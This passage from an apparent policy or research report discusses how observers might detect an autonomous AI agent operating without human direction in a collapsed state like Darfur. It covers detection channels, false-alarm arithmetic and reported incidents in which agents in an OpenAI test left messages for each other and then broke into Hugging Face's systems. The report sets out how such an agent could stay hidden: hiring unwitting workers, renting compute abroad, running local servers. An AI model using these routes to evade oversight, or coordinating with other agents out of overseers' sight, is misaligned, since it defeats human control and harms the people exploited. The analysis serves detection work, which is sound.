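According to the study, agents that can carry out attacks are so new that researchers have hardly begun to study how to recognise them, and governments have almost no data on how common they are. The study's recommendations are therefore plans for building detection, with no measured error rates yet.

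### What the other channels would show

An undirected AI in a collapsed state might hire people, move money, run its own machines or rent computing abroad. Each could leave a trace in channels unrelated to AI.

| Channel | What it might show | A human explanation that fits as well |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Generators, solar panels or cooling units at a building with local machines | A clinic, a cold store or a cryptocurrency mine |
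| Videos and posts | Job offers, or workers guarding a site | A trader or an armed group is hiring |
| Conflict data | An attack by guards the AI had paid, listed under an unidentified armed group | A local militia |
| Phone and displacement data | A few dozen workers' phones gathering at a new place | A gold mine or an aid distribution |
| Aid monitoring | Payments to recipients the AI had invented | Fraud by officials or camp managers |
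| UN expert panels | Front companies, bank accounts and shipments of equipment | Sanctions evasion |
| Internet measurement | Probably nothing, or a slight rise in active addresses | A new office or internet café |
| Malware telemetry | Attacks from a local address | A criminal abroad using a hijacked router |
| Cloud companies' records | A customer who rents computing around the clock | A start-up with a busy website |

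Most of the explanations in the right-hand column are more likely than an AI. Several of these traces would also be too faint for the channel that would need to detect them. ACLED would record a killing by hired guards if a source reported it, but the movements of a few dozen phones would not stand out in a town at war.

Outsiders would be most likely to find witnesses among the people an AI hired. Suppose an AI agent pays a man in Nyala to rent a warehouse, buy diesel and plug in some servers. A researcher who later meets him in Chad might learn that he never saw his employer, who answered messages within seconds at any hour. These details would be only weak evidence of an AI, because smugglers also hide their identities and some employers pay others to answer messages at night. North Korean IT workers have kept jobs for months at companies that did not know who they were.

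The man's testimony is good evidence about the warehouse, since he was there when the servers arrived, but he knows no more than the researcher about the employer on the other end of the phone. A video call might have convinced him that he was working for a person, but the video could have been generated.

Payments have the same weakness as evidence. If the agent is paid in cryptocurrency, the coins might move at times and in amounts that suggest a program, but exchanges, traders and thieves all use programs to move coins. An investigator who traces the coins to an exchange may find an account in a real person's name, but that person could be the owner of the business or someone who rented out his identity for $50.

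An agent that rents computing abroad might leave no trace in the collapsed state. The cloud company knows the customer's stated name, the payment method and how much computing the account uses, but it may not know what the programs do. If the agent uses a commercial AI model, the model's provider knows much more, as Anthropic did in 2025.

An agent running on local machines is harder to detect, because a small site can escape satellites, internet monitors and malware telemetry. The best evidence would be on the machines. Someone with access to them could find the model's files and perhaps a record of its instructions, which could answer the last three questions. Without that access, an outsider would have to combine weak signs from several channels, and a secretive person could produce all of the same signs.

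### One case among 10,000 anomalies

A further difficulty is that undirected AI is probably very rare. For example, observers might collect 10,000 unexplained anomalies from a collapsed state, of which an undirected AI caused one. They might have a test that recognises such an AI 90 per cent of the time and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everything else. No such test exists, and these error rates are optimistic.

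The test would raise about 100 false alarms. The chance that any particular flag is right is

(1 × 0.9) / (1 × 0.9 + 9,999 × 0.01) ≈ 0.9%.

For a flag to be right half the time, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 1 per cent to 0.009 per cent, or about one in 11,000.

In a country with working police, 100 false alarms would be only a nuisance. The test has cut 10,000 places to about 100, and officers could visit them all in a few weeks. Malaysia has raided far more cryptocurrency mines than that. In Darfur, an outside observer might manage to get two or three of them checked, and would most likely find only a gold trader's generator.

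A second test with the same error rates could help considerably if its errors were unrelated to the first test's. It would reduce the 100 false alarms to about one, and there would be a 45 per cent chance that the AI was operating in a place flagged by both tests. But the errors may well be related. If most of the false alarms came from criminals using AI agents, another test that looks for signs of AI would flag nearly all of them again.

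This problem has grown in 2026 because many more people now use agents for crime. Anthropic reports that the method it found in the 2025 campaign has since spread to every class of attacker it investigates, from intelligence services to lone individuals. Its September report describes two people in Hunan, China, apparently undergraduates, who ran groups of agents against about 50 organisations. Anthropic says that an operation's sophistication no longer reliably shows who is behind it. In a separate analysis of 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse, Anthropic found that high-risk users now differ from low-risk ones mainly in how they organise the AI's work, not in technical skill.

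One company caught these cases on its own service, so they don't measure how common AI-assisted crime is. But they fit other evidence, such as the thousands of exposed AI hacking tools Shadowserver found in November. In the attacks Anthropic describes, people still chose the targets and reviewed what the agents had stolen.

Suppose the observers had a perfect test for whether an AI agent was involved. If people with agents had caused 9 of the 10,000 anomalies and an undirected AI had caused one, a positive result would mean a one in ten chance that no person was directing the AI. If people with agents had caused 999, the chance would be one in 1,000. As more people use agents, signs of an AI become weaker evidence that no person is directing it, and better tools for recognising AI would not change that.

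### Reasons to think someone would notice

Observers have a better chance of detecting an AI than the calculation suggests, because an AI in a collapsed state would still need computing and money from outside. Only a few companies make the best chips, and most of the AI's customers, victims, banks and suppliers would be in countries with police, auditors and working computer security teams. For example, if it ran a fraud from Nyala against pensioners in Germany, the victims would complain in Germany.

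Companies that sell AI can also observe activity in places that few other outsiders can reach. The Next Web reported that Anthropic found a group in northern Yemen using Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. The group test-fired a rocket, apparently without success. The World Food Programme has had to close its operations in northern Yemen, and a UN panel would struggle to get an inspector into a missile workshop there. Anthropic learned about the work because the group sent its requests to Anthropic's own computers.

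Real agents are not especially discreet, either. In the 2025 campaign, Claude often overstated what it had found and sometimes reported passwords that did not work. Most of the actions in the Hugging Face attack failed, and each failure could have left a record. An agent that had to support itself for months would have many chances to make a mistake that an attentive observer could notice.

Observers now have AI too. Hugging Face used it to raise the first alarm and then to reconstruct the intrusion in hours, which it thought would normally take days. Anthropic used Claude to analyze the data from the 2025 campaign. AI could also help a small team search years of satellite images or compare thousands of company records.

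But safety filters can stop investigators from using these tools. When Hugging Face's staff gave the attack records to commercial models, the filters blocked the work because the models could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, which it ran on its own machines. A national response team in a poor country may not have machines that can run such a model. Faster searching also produces more false alarms to check.

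People can have good evidence and still not understand it. OpenAI ran the agents, owned the machines and kept the logs. In late May, one of its teams saw agents leaving messages for each other. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, and staff correctly traced the activity to a test but were advised that they did not need to stop it. The managers who handled a related failure on 5 July did not understand what the messages meant. Less than a week later, the agents entered Hugging Face's systems.

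The actor's dependence on watched countries also helps investigators less once a trail leads back to the collapsed state. German police might establish that the pensioners' money went to an account controlled from Nyala, and that the messages came from a satellite dish there. That would give them good reason to think that something was wrong and that software was involved. But they would probably need the computer to learn whether a person was behind it, and they would have no one in Nyala to ask for it.
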